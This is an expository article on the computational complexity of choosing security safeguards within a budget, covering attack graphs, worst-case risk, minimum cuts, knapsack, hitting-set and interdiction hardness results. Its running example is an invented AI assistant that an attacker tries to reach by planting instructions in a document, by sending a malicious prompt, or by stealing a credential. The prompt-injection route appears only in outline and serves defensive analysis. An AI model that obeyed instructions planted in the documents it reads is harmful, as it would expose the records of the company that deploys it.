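# The computational complexity of allocating a limited security budget across the layers of a system

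## The allocation problem and the terms needed to state it

The defender of a computer system can rarely afford every protection, and so has to choose among them, knowing that an attacker will study the result and go for the weakest place left. This is the problem of allocating a security budget. Its computational complexity is how much work it takes to find the best set of protections, and how fast that work grows as the system gets larger. A laptop can find the best answer to some versions of the problem almost at once, even for a very large system. For other versions, no known method is both always exact and always fast, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

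Engineers call stacking protections defence in depth. Agnarsson, Greenlaw and Kantabutra (2018), in *The complexity of cyber attacks in a new layered-security model*, note that a single machine may carry antivirus software, intrusion prevention, a firewall, encryption and restriction policies, while web proxies and router access lists guard the network around it. Each protection has a cost, and an attacker has some chance of getting past it. Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria (2019), in *Scalable min-max multi-objective cyber-security optimisation over probabilistic attack graphs*, turned the choice among such protections into a mathematical problem in which an attacker moves through the system in several stages and a defender picks a set of protections that keeps both risk and cost low.

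### The parts of the model

A small invented system serves to fix the vocabulary. A company runs an AI assistant that can look things up in a customer database, and an attacker wants the records. There are three ways to reach them:

- **Document route.** The attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant will read. The document has to get past a filter, and the assistant's request then has to get through the tool gateway, the software that passes its calls on to the database.
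- **Prompt route.** The attacker types a malicious request. It has to get past a classifier, and then through the same gateway.
- **Credential route.** The attacker steals an employee's login and enters through the employee's account, without touching the assistant at all.

A *component* is a part of the system that an attacker can pass through or aim at. The components here are the filter, the classifier, the gateway, the account and the database. A *layer* is a group of components at the same stage between the attacker and the target. The filter and the classifier form one layer because both screen what comes in, and the gateway forms the next. The credential route bypasses both layers.

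An *attack route* is a sequence of steps from the attacker's starting point to the target. An *attack graph* combines all the routes into a single graph, with attacker positions as nodes and attack steps as edges. In *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022), a node represents a set of privileges the attacker holds, and an edge represents a vulnerability that yields further privileges. Routes can share edges. In the AI assistant's graph, two routes share the gateway step, so a defence placed there works against both.

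A *safeguard* is a single defence that the defender can buy only as a whole. Security papers usually call it a "control" or "countermeasure". It has a cost, and it lowers the attacker's chance of success at one or more steps. Buczkowski and colleagues record both the money a safeguard costs and the inconvenience it causes, such as downtime, but a single number is enough for the basic problem. The safeguards that the defender buys form a *portfolio*, which is affordable if its total cost stays within the budget.

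### Worst-case risk

Write C for the set of safeguards on offer, S for a portfolio, c(S) for its cost and B for the budget. Let p_e(S) be the attacker's chance of success at step e once S is in place. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, measure a portfolio by the attacker's chance of success on the best route it leaves open:

$$R(S)=\max_{\text{routes } \pi}\ \prod_{e\in\pi}p_e(S)$$

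The defender then looks for the affordable portfolio that makes this number smallest:

$$\min_{S\subseteq C,\ c(S)\le B}\ R(S)$$

R(S) is the *worst-case risk*. p_e(S) is the chance of success at the unguarded step, multiplied by the fraction that each relevant safeguard in S leaves. Malacaria and Zhang set the unguarded chance to 1, so any route on which the defender has bought nothing has a risk of 1. They call the leftover fraction "effectiveness", which is confusing because a lower number means a better safeguard.

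Buczkowski and colleagues describe this as two nested problems, with the attacker's maximisation inside the defender's minimisation. Their toy example shows why the defender cannot simply buy the strongest safeguards. The defender may pick two of four safeguards. One pair leaves fractions of 0.1 and 0.2 at the steps it guards, yet the attacker still reaches the target with probability 1 by a route that neither safeguard touches. If the defender keeps the 0.1 safeguard and swaps the other for an equally strong one in a better position, that probability falls to 0.2.

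The measure uses the maximum over routes because an average would reward the defender for closing routes that the attacker can avoid. But the maximum is the same for one open route at 0.4 as for ten open routes at 0.4, although an attacker who can try again after a failure would much rather have ten. Varshney and Wu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*, accept the measure for an attacker who concentrates a campaign on the best available route.

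Multiplying the step probabilities also requires an assumption. The product is correct if the steps succeed or fail independently, but Varshney and Wu point out that it is enough for each probability to be the chance of success given that the attacker has already reached that step. Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together, and then multiplying separately measured fractions understates the risk.

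### A worked example

In the AI assistant's system every unguarded step succeeds with probability 1. Four safeguards are on sale, and their effects are independent.

| Safeguard | Step it guards | Cost | Fraction of success left |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, gateway approval | Tool gateway | 3 | 0.4 |
| F, document filter | Filter step | 2 | 0.5 |
| P, prompt classifier | Classifier step | 2 | 0.5 |
| K, hardware key | Account step | 2 | 0.1 |

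Four safeguards allow sixteen portfolios. In the eight without K, the stolen credential always works, so the risk is 1 whatever else the defender has bought. That leaves the eight with K.

| Portfolio | Cost | Document route | Prompt route | Credential route | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| K, F | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| K, P | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| K, G | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
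| K, F, P | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| K, G, F | 7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| K, G, P | 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| K, G, F, P | 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A budget below 5 does not reduce the risk by this measure, because it leaves at least one route unprotected. A budget of 5 buys G and K and reduces the risk to 0.4. A budget of 6 could buy K, F and P instead, but that choice is worse because the gateway is on two routes and each filter is on only one.

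At a budget of 7, the defender can add F or P to G and K, but neither changes the risk because the attacker takes the route without the new filter. The risk drops to 0.2 only at a budget of 9, when both filters are in place. The document filter therefore halves the risk for a defender who already holds G, K and P, but does not reduce it for one who holds only G and K.

### The attacker's best route is a shortest path

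Anyone can find the attacker's best route by looking when there are only three, but large attack graphs have far too many routes to inspect this way. For example, a graph with 30 layers of two components each, where an attacker in one layer can move to either component of the next, has only 120 steps but more than a billion routes.

Logarithms remove the difficulty. Give each step a length equal to minus the logarithm of its success probability:

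$$\ell_e(S)=-\log p_e(S)$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the length of a route, added up step by step, is minus the logarithm of the attacker's chance of success along it. A likelier route is a shorter one. The attacker's best response to a portfolio, meaning the best choice given what the defender has done, is then the shortest path from the starting point to the target, and

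$$R(S)=e^{-d(S)}$$

where d(S) is the length of that path in natural logarithms. Varshney and Wu prove a slightly more general version, in which targets differ in value and the attacker weighs the value of each against its distance.

In the example, a safeguard that leaves 0.5 of the risk adds 0.69 to the length of its step, gateway approval adds 0.92, and the hardware key adds 2.30. An unguarded step has length zero. With all four safeguards in place, the document and prompt routes each have length 1.61 and the credential route has length 2.30. The shortest length, 1.61, converts back to a risk of 0.2. The defender therefore spends the budget on lengthening steps to make the shortest path as long as possible.

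Finding a shortest path is computationally easy. The standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, starts at the attacker's position. It repeatedly fixes the distance to the nearest remaining node, then updates the distances to the nodes one step beyond it. The algorithm requires every length to be zero or more, which holds here because each length is minus the logarithm of a probability, and a probability never exceeds 1. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes and steps. Varshney and Wu note that one pass through the nodes in order is enough if the graph has no cycles.

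One exception is a safeguard that makes a step impossible, because the step then has a probability of zero, and zero has no logarithm. This problem comes up in *FASHION* (2019), an optimisation model for virtualised networks. The simple remedy is to delete the step from the graph.

### Why counting portfolios proves nothing

The attacker's side of the basic problem is therefore easy, but the defender's side looks harder. With n safeguards there are 2ⁿ portfolios, since the defender can take or leave each one. Malacaria and Zhang's model of a ransomware attack has only seven nodes and two routes, but its 37 safeguards allow about 137 billion portfolios, including those that exceed the budget. With 60 safeguards, a computer that checked a billion portfolios a second would need more than 36 years to check them all.

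A large number of possible portfolios does not by itself make the allocation problem hard. The attacker's problem has a billion routes, yet an algorithm finds the best one after examining 120 steps. Choosing a portfolio can be similarly easy. If the system has a single route and all safeguards cost the same, the defender can buy safeguards in order of the fraction they leave, smallest first, until the money runs out, without examining all 2ⁿ portfolios. A large number of options rules out only exhaustive search, and a proof that the problem is hard must cover every possible method.

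### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory makes such statements about yes-or-no questions. For the allocation problem, the question is whether some portfolio within budget B has a worst-case risk of at most r. A fast method for answering this question can also find the lowest achievable risk quickly, by trying different values of r.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations stays below a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. In this field, "fast" means polynomial time. If the work grows with the cube of the input size, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight, whereas in an exhaustive search over portfolios, adding a single safeguard doubles the work.

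*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. Allocation is in NP because a program can check a portfolio by adding up its costs and running a shortest-path algorithm. Finding a solution may be harder. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

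A *reduction* is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If a program can quickly turn every friend-group question into an allocation question with the same yes-or-no answer, then a fast algorithm for allocation would also solve the friend-group problem, so allocation is at least as hard. The reverse translation, from allocation into a hard problem, does not show that allocation is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

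A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. If it is also in NP, it is *NP-complete*. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) considers this a better reason to believe that P and NP differ than the many failed attempts to find such an algorithm, though it is not a proof. Reducing one known NP-hard problem to a new problem shows that the new one is also NP-hard. Malacaria and Zhang describe choosing a portfolio on an attack graph as NP-hard.

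The label applies to a problem as a whole, not to any particular system. It means that no algorithm is exact and fast on every input unless P equals NP. Individual cases can still be easy, and the four-safeguard example can be solved without any theory. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow argues that a proof of NP-completeness, once seen as a reason to give up, is now the point at which to start trying other approaches, because modern tools solve or approximate many practical cases well.

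### Approximation ratios

One such approach is to accept an answer that is provably close to the best. An algorithm for a minimisation problem has *approximation ratio* α if its answer is at most α times the optimum on every input. In the example, a program with a budget of 9 that stopped at G and K would return 0.4 when 0.2 was possible, a factor of 2. An approximation ratio of 2 would guarantee that the program never exceeds that factor on any input.

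The strength of an approximation guarantee depends on the scale used to measure the result. Suppose path length is the negative logarithm of risk, and an algorithm guarantees a shortest attack path at least half as long as the best achievable one. If the lowest achievable risk is 0.01, the guarantee allows a risk of up to 0.1, which is ten times higher.

Some NP-hard problems can be approximated as closely as one likes. Agnarsson and colleagues study an attacker with a limited budget who breaks into nested containers to steal as much value as possible. Finding the maximum is NP-hard in general, but their approximation algorithm gets within any chosen fraction ε of it in time proportional to n³/ε² for n containers. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as long.

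### Where P versus NP stands

Every hardness result of this kind holds unless P equals NP. Whether they are equal was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. A problem can therefore be NP-hard without taking exponential time, though people often treat the two as the same. The refutation has no practical effect for now. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's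 claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), found that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer. The result also does not carry over to all of NP. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it gives no improvement for Subset Sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, which is closely related to spending a budget exactly.

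On 23 November both companies proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence that P and NP are different to 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% following the October refutation. He would not guess whether a proof was a day or a year away. Even a proof might change little for someone allocating a security budget. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP but the algorithm could be too slow to use, and if they differ, solvers may still work well on the cases people care about.

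## Which versions are easy and which are NP-hard

The allocation problem that Malacaria and Zhang call NP-hard combines several complications. The defender must buy each safeguard whole or not at all, safeguards differ in price and strength, one safeguard may act in several places, and the attacker has many routes and perhaps many targets. Changing one feature at a time shows which of these complications make the problem NP-hard even when everything else is as simple as possible, and which do not.

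### Spending that the defender can divide

A company can buy some defences in any amount, such as hours of log review, where each extra hour usually achieves a little less than the one before. If the defender can divide the whole budget this finely and returns diminish everywhere, they can find the best plan by repeatedly moving a euro from where it does less good to where it would do more. Once no such transfer helps, the plan is the best possible, because diminishing returns ensure that no larger change would help either.

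Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, prove a precise version of this for a commander who has to win on every battlefield and wants as many survivors as possible. Once a battlefield has enough soldiers to win, each extra soldier adds less to the number of survivors than the last. There is exactly one best allocation, and in it an extra soldier would add the same number of survivors on every battlefield. A program can find that number by trying values until the corresponding allocation uses exactly the whole army.

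Worst-case risk on an attack graph behaves in the same way. Suppose each unit of money spent at a step removes the same fraction of the attacker's remaining chance there. On the logarithmic scale, each unit then adds a fixed length a_e to step e, on top of the length b_e that the step already has. Let x_e be the spending at step e, and d(v) the attacker's distance from the start s to position v. The defender's problem is

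$$\max\ d(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s)=0,\quad d(v)\le d(u)+b_e+a_e x_e\ \text{ for every step } e=(u,v),\quad \sum_e x_e\le B,\quad x_e\ge 0$$

where t is the target. This is a linear program: the goal and all the constraints are linear, and algorithms solve such programs in polynomial time. It needs one distance constraint per step, not one per route. According to Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2007), in *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems*, Fulkerson and Harding were the first to study how to lengthen a shortest path under a budget.

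In the AI assistant's system, the lowest achievable risk with a budget of 7 was 0.4 when the defender had to buy whole safeguards. If the defender could buy any fraction of each safeguard and get the same fraction of its length, the lowest risk would fall to 0.25. The best plan would buy all of gateway approval for 3, spend about 1.4 on each of the two filters and spend the remaining 1.2 on the hardware key, giving all three routes a length of 1.40.

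Models of layered physical security usually treat spending as divisible. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025) derives formulas for the best spending in a system of connected layers, such as a school, and applies them to data on school shootings. Against probabilistic risk, where the attacker does not react to the defences, the defender should invest more in the outer layers than in the inner ones. A strategic attacker looks for the weakest layer, so the defender should split the money so that the attacker is indifferent between layers. As with the three equal routes above, if the attacker preferred one layer, the defender should spend the next euro there.

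*Optimizing defensive resource allocation in layered systems* (2026), a later study of schools and similar sites, considers a mix of strategic and non-strategic attackers. Strengthening the outer layers still lowers the risk, because they also protect everything inside them. A plan designed only for strategic attackers can be the wrong choice when the attacker is probably non-strategic. The advice about outer layers assumes that an intruder has to pass through them, which is not true of the AI assistant's credential route.

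### Blocking every route to one target

Now suppose the safeguards are indivisible again, but each one completely blocks a single step and has no other effect. The defender wants the cheapest way to block every route to one target. A set of steps whose removal blocks every route is a *cut*, and the cheapest cut is a *minimum cut*.

Algorithms find the cheapest cut by solving a flow problem. Each step becomes a pipe whose capacity is the price of blocking it, and steps that no safeguard can block have unlimited capacity. The problem is to find the largest amount of water that can flow from the attacker's starting point to the target. All of the water has to cross every cut, so no cut can cost less than the flow. By a classical theorem, the largest flow equals the cost of the cheapest cut, and polynomial-time algorithms compute both.

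If the assistant's four safeguards blocked their steps completely, the credential pipe would carry 2 units. The document and prompt pipes could carry 2 each, but they meet at the gateway, which carries only 3. The largest flow is therefore 5, so every blocking set costs at least 5, which is the combined cost of gateway approval and the hardware key.

This version is easy even though safeguards are indivisible and have different prices. Buying fractions of safeguards would not save money, because the linear program for a minimum cut always has an optimal solution that cuts each step completely or not at all.

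Defence in depth requires at least some number ℓ of guarded steps on every route, and Khachiyan and colleagues explain why this version is easy too. The attacker's positions can be grouped by the smallest number of guarded steps needed to reach them. The guarded steps from group zero to group one form a cut, those from group one to group two form another, and so on up to group ℓ. Any valid defence therefore contains ℓ cuts with no step in common. Conversely, any ℓ such cuts put at least ℓ guarded steps on every route. Khachiyan and colleagues report that an algorithm by Wagner finds the cheapest set of ℓ such cuts in polynomial time, even when steps have different prices.

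This solves one version of the worst-case risk problem. Suppose each step takes at most one safeguard, and the attacker succeeds with probability q at a guarded step and always succeeds at an unguarded one. With at least ℓ barriers on every route, the risk is at most q^ℓ. The defender can raise ℓ from 1 until the cheapest collection of safeguards that puts ℓ barriers on every route exceeds the budget. If each safeguard halves the attacker's chance and the budget covers three barriers per route, the risk is 0.125.

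### Whole safeguards with different prices and strengths

Once safeguards differ in strength as well as price, the problem is NP-hard on a single route. The proof is a reduction from *knapsack*, a standard NP-hard problem in which each item i has a cost c_i and a value v_i, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total cost stays within a limit. The reduction builds a route with one step per item, where the safeguard at step i costs c_i and adds v_i to the length of the route. The longest route the defender can afford then corresponds to the most valuable set of items.

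Buying the safeguard with the most length per unit of money first can leave the defender with money they cannot use. Suppose the budget is 10. Safeguard A costs 6 and adds a length of 1.3, while B and C cost 5 each and add 1.0 each. A gives the most length per unit of money, but buying it leaves 4, which is too little for B or C, and the risk is 0.27. Buying B and C instead reduces the risk to 0.14.

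Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, encode the knapsack problem in a system where the only route to each of n targets is a direct step from a single starting point. For each step, the defender can buy a sensor that detects half of the intrusions there. The attacker's penalty for being caught is so small that attacking every target is always worthwhile. A sensor on the step to target i reduces the defender's expected loss by v_i, so choosing sensors means solving knapsack. Because the attacker attacks every target whatever the defender does, randomising the choice of sensors does not help the defender, and the hardness does not depend on the attacker responding strategically.

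It is also a weak form of hardness, because *dynamic programming* deals with it. The method solves the problem for every smaller budget first and reuses the answers. Let L_i(m) be the greatest length the defender can buy from the first i safeguards with m units of money. Either the best choice skips safeguard i, or it buys i and spends the other m − c_i units as well as possible:

$$L_i(m)=\max\{L_{i-1}(m),\ L_{i-1}(m-c_i)+v_i\}$$

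When m is smaller than c_i, only the first option applies. With 60 safeguards and a budget of 10,000 units, the program fills in about 600,000 entries in a fraction of a second, whereas exhaustive search would take 36 years.

This is consistent with NP-hardness because the work grows with the budget, while the input contains only the budget's digits, so each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. An algorithm like this runs in *pseudopolynomial* time, and an NP-hard problem that has one is *weakly* NP-hard. Such a problem is difficult only when the numbers are enormous. Security budgets are rarely precise enough to require such numbers, and a defender can keep the numbers small by counting in thousands of euros.

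The problem remains hard even when spending can be divided finely, if returns increase. Monitoring, for instance, might be of little use until it covers nearly every machine. Slavík and Švígler study increasing returns for a commander who divides units among several battlefields to destroy as many enemy units as possible. Each extra unit sent to a battlefield destroys more than the last, up to the number that wipes out the enemy there. The best plan sends that number to some battlefields, a smaller number to at most one other, and none to the rest.

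Choosing which battlefields to fill is NP-hard, which Slavík and Švígler prove by reduction from Subset Sum. For each number in the list, they create a battlefield where that many units destroy exactly as many enemies, while a smaller force destroys less than one enemy per unit. An army of S units can therefore destroy S enemies only if the battlefields it fills need exactly S units in total. This problem, too, is only weakly NP-hard, because when the army and the thresholds are whole numbers, dynamic programming finds the best plan for R units on n battlefields in about n²R operations.

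Even choosing among all-or-nothing purchases becomes easy with a small change of goal. If the commander only wants to win on as many battlefields as possible, he or she does best by taking them in order of the force they need, smallest first. A defender whose targets are equally valuable and separately protected can likewise secure the cheapest ones first.

### One safeguard that acts on many steps

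Routes that share a step, like the two that meet at the assistant's gateway, cause no difficulty because a minimum cut accounts for them automatically. A different kind of sharing arises when one purchase removes several steps, which may be far apart in the graph. For example, updating a software library closes the same hole on every machine that uses it.

Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, label each step in an attack graph with the kind of attack it uses. A *critical set* is a set of attack kinds whose prevention leaves the intruder with no route to the goal. They prove that deciding whether a critical set of a given size exists is NP-complete. The reduction is from *hitting set*, the problem of finding the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a collection. They turn each set into a route whose steps are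 labelled with the set's members. Preventing a group of attack kinds then blocks every route exactly when the group includes a member of every set.

Their small instance has three routes. Here is a version with invented attack kinds:

- The first route uses a stolen password and an unpatched library.
- The second uses the unpatched library and excessive permissions.
- The third uses only the unpatched library.

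Patching the library everywhere blocks all three routes. If the third route instead used a stolen password and excessive permissions, each kind of attack would appear on two of the three routes, so blocking them all would take two countermeasures, and any two would work. This is easy to see with three routes, but no known method is fast on every large collection. The problem stays NP-hard even if every route uses only two kinds of attack, a special case known as *vertex cover*.

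This problem is hard even when every countermeasure costs 1, so its difficulty does not depend on large numbers. Dynamic programming over the budget, which worked for knapsack, does not help here because a table indexed by money spent does not record which routes are still open, and recording them could require exponentially many entries.

Checking a proposed set of measures remains easy. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing note that a program can delete the steps those measures prevent and test whether the attacker's goal is still reachable, in time proportional to the size of the graph. They also point out that an attack graph can represent a collection of sets very compactly. A graph whose size is proportional to n can contain a route for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n kinds of attack.

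The number of attack kinds can still be small enough for exhaustive search. Jha and colleagues' example network has two hosts and four kinds of attack. An intruder needs three of the four kinds to take over the database host, and the other, a buffer overflow, is optional. Preventing any one of those three therefore protects the host. A larger version with four hosts and eight kinds of attack produced a graph of 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. If each countermeasure stopped one kind everywhere, there would still be only 256 combinations to check, each quick to test. For larger cases, Jha and colleagues offer a greedy method with a guarantee.

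The hardness depends on buying whole countermeasures. *Modeling Arbitrary Layers of Continuous-Level Defenses in Facing with Strategic Attackers* lets the defender divide spending continuously among defences that can each protect any chosen group of targets, and gives methods for finding the equilibrium. The linear program above also allows shared defences, because a step's length can include contributions from several purchases. In the harder three-route instance, suppose a full countermeasure adds one unit of length to each step it affects. Buying half of each of the three countermeasures gives every route one unit of length and costs 1.5 in total, compared with 2 for the same protection using whole countermeasures.

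### Several targets and too little money for all of them

A minimum cut protects a single target. It also works for several targets if the defender must protect them all, because connecting each one to an added final node reduces the problem to protecting that node. The problem becomes hard when the budget can protect only some of the targets and the defender has to choose which.

Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best placement of sensors on a network's edges is NP-hard even in a simple case, where the attacker's reply is still a shortest-path problem. The attacker sees the sensors before choosing routes. There is one starting point, every sensor costs 1 and never misses an intruder, and all targets are equally valuable. The attacker strikes exactly the targets that have an unwatched route, so the defender tries to cut off as many targets as possible.

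The reduction is from CLIQUE, which asks whether a group of n people contains r who are all friends with each other. Each person becomes a target, and each friendship becomes an edge between two targets. Each target also gets enough private two-step paths from the attacker's starting point to have exactly 2n + 1 connections.

To cut off a group of r targets, the defender has to watch all of their connections except the friendships inside the group. Those r targets have r(2n + 1) connections in total, and this count includes each internal friendship twice. The number of sensors needed is therefore

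$$r(2n+1)-2\times(\text{friendships inside the group})$$

A group with more internal friendships takes fewer sensors to protect. The minimum is r(2n + 1) − r(r − 1) sensors, which is enough only when all members are friends with each other. Lin and colleagues set the budget to this number. They also show that cutting off more than r targets always takes more sensors, so the defender can save r targets only if such a group exists.

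For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cem are all friends with one another, and Dee is friends only with Cem. Each target has nine connections. For r = 3, the budget is 27 − 6 = 21.

| Group to protect | Friendships inside | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cem | 3 | 21 |
| Ann, Cem, Dee | 2 | 23 |
| Ben, Cem, Dee | 2 | 23 |
| Ann, Ben, Dee | 1 | 25 |

The defender can protect three targets within the budget only by picking the three mutual friends. As with hitting set, the numbers stay small. The budget in this construction never exceeds n(2n + 1), so a method whose running time was polynomial in the budget would solve CLIQUE in polynomial time.

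The problem is hard here because the defender gains something for every target saved, and saving targets together costs less than saving them separately. If the attacker strikes only the most valuable reachable target, the defender gains nothing from saving other targets while that one remains reachable. This version is easy with perfect sensors, even if the targets differ in value. For each target value, the defender can compute a minimum cut that protects every target worth more, then choose the lowest value whose cut fits the budget.

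### Making the attacker's shortest route longer

A defender who cannot afford to block every route may still be able to force the attacker onto a longer one. In *shortest-path interdiction*, the defender removes steps within a budget to make the shortest remaining route as long as possible, which lowers the worst-case risk. Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber (1995) prove in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes* that finding the k steps whose removal lengthens the shortest route most is NP-hard, even when all steps have the same length.

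Khachiyan and colleagues reduce from vertex cover in their own hardness proof, and a simple construction from the same problem shows why interdiction is hard. In this construction, a building has n numbered doors between the entrance and a vault, one for each vertex. Door i is 2i units from the entrance and N − 2i units from the vault, where N = 2n + 2, so every route through a single door has length N. For each edge in the vertex-cover problem, a passage runs from the lower-numbered door to the higher-numbered one and is one unit shorter than the distance between their positions. An intruder who takes just one passage therefore reaches the vault after N − 1 units.

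The defender has k locks and wants no route shorter than N. Locking either door of a passage makes it useless to the intruder, so the defender must lock at least one door of every passage, which is the vertex cover problem. Blocking a passage or a corridor has no advantage over locking the door next to it, because every route through the passage or corridor also goes through that door.

With three doors and a passage between every pair, N is 8. The route through all three doors has length 6, and each two-door route has length 7. One lock leaves two doors open, so the shortest route has length at most 7. Two locks raise this to 8, and three block the building. A lock that adds two units of length works as well as one that removes the step, so the problem is also hard for safeguards that only reduce the attacker's chance of success.

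The problem of putting several equal barriers on every route is easy, even though those barriers also lengthen the attacker's shortest path. In that version, a route's length is just the number of barriers on it. In the building, the routes differ in length even before any barriers are added, and the defender gains by choosing which detour to force.

The single shared budget also contributes to the difficulty. Khachiyan and colleagues consider a version in which each position v has its own allowance k(v), the number of outgoing steps that the defender may block there. They solve it with an extension of Dijkstra's algorithm that works backwards from the target. At each position, the defender blocks the k(v) outgoing steps that offer the shortest routes to the target, leaving the attacker to take the next best. The same blocking plan is best for every starting point, so decisions at different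 positions never conflict. Khachiyan and colleagues suggest applying this to inspections against smuggling, where inspectors are already assigned to places. An organisation whose teams each have a fixed budget faces a similar problem, but deciding how to divide the money among the teams is the hard part.

Very small budgets are also manageable, because for any fixed k, a program can try every set of k steps in polynomial time. A graph with 120 steps has 280,840 sets of three, which a computer can check easily, but more than 100 trillion sets of ten.

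Even approximate solutions can be hard to find. Khachiyan and colleagues prove that if the defender can remove only a fixed number of steps, it is NP-hard to guarantee a shortest route within any factor below 2 of the longest achievable. If the defender fixes the length instead, it is NP-hard to guarantee a number of removals within a factor of about 1.36 of the minimum. Relaxing both requirements helps little. Even with almost 3% more removals than the optimal plan uses, no fast algorithm can guarantee clearly more than half the optimal length, unless P equals NP.

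Assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, Lee (2016) goes much further in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* and rules out every constant-factor approximation, even for algorithms that may exceed the budget by a constant factor. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other, and it states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which hardly any can.

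An algorithm that guarantees only a tenth of the best length could leave a risk of 63% where 1% was possible. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee even that on every input.

### How the features compare

All the NP-hard versions except the one with increasing returns involve indivisible purchases. If the defender could buy any fraction of a safeguard and get the same fraction of its length, the linear program would solve the single-route, shared-safeguard and interdiction problems. Minimising the total expected loss from an attacker who always strikes every one of several targets would also be easy, because it would be a convex program, a more general form of linear program. But minimum cut is easy even though its purchases are indivisible, so the other features determine whether a problem is hard and how hard it is.

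| Version of the problem | Complexity | Feature that does the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible spending, diminishing returns | Easy | Small transfers lead to the best plan | Slavík and Švígler |
| Divisible spending, increasing returns | Weakly NP-hard | Partly completed defences waste money | Slavík and Švígler |
| Block every route to one target, one step per safeguard | Easy (minimum cut) | Each purchase affects one step, and every route must close | Khachiyan and colleagues |
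| Equal barriers, unguarded steps always succeed | Easy (several cuts) | Only the number of barriers on a route matters | Khachiyan and colleagues |
| One route, whole safeguards of different price and strength | Weakly NP-hard (knapsack) | Purchases do not fit the budget neatly | Lin and colleagues, for the related version with separate targets |
| One safeguard acts on many steps | NP-hard (hitting set) | Purchases overlap across routes | Jha and colleagues |
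| Several targets, budget too small for all | NP-hard (CLIQUE) | Partial credit, with targets cheaper to protect together | Lin and colleagues |
| Lengthen the shortest route, one shared budget | NP-hard; no constant-factor approximation under the Unique Games Conjecture | Choosing which detours to force | Bar-Noy and colleagues; Lee |
| Lengthen the shortest route, separate allowance at each position | Easy | Decisions at different positions do not compete for money | Khachiyan and colleagues |

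## When the attacker's own problem is hard

In the versions above, the defender could evaluate a portfolio quickly, usually by computing a shortest path. When the attacker also has a limited budget and must work out how best to spend it, even evaluating a single portfolio is a hard problem, and finding the best one can be harder than any problem in NP.

### An attacker on a budget

The layered model of Agnarsson and colleagues, which they call the *game-over model*, describes a system as a set of containers, some inside others. Each container holds a prize and costs something to break into, and the attacker has to open the outer containers before the inner ones. The game is over if the attacker can collect prizes worth at least a threshold G without spending more than a budget A. If k_i is the cost of breaking into container i and v_i is the value of its prize, the attacker's problem is

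$$\max_{T}\ \sum_{i\in T}v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in T}k_i\le A$$

where T is a set of containers that includes every container surrounding one of its members. Unlike an attack route, T can branch, and the attacker pays for a shared outer layer only once. Here is a small invented system:

| Container | Lies inside | Cost to break into | Value of prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | – | 3 | 1 |
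| File server | Office network | 2 | 4 |
| Customer database | Office network | 4 | 7 |
| Cloud account | – | 5 | 6 |

With a budget of 7, the attacker's best option is to enter the office network and then the database, for prizes worth 8. With a budget of 9, the attacker can also enter the file server, which brings the total to 12. If G is 10, the system withstands an attacker with a budget of 7 but not one with a budget of 9.

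When no container lies inside another, this is the knapsack problem, so the general case is NP-hard. Agnarsson and colleagues identify several easier cases:

- If every break-in costs the same and the attacker can afford m of them, dynamic programming finds the best attack on n containers in about m²n operations.
- If the costs are whole numbers, about A²n operations are enough, which is pseudopolynomial, as for knapsack.
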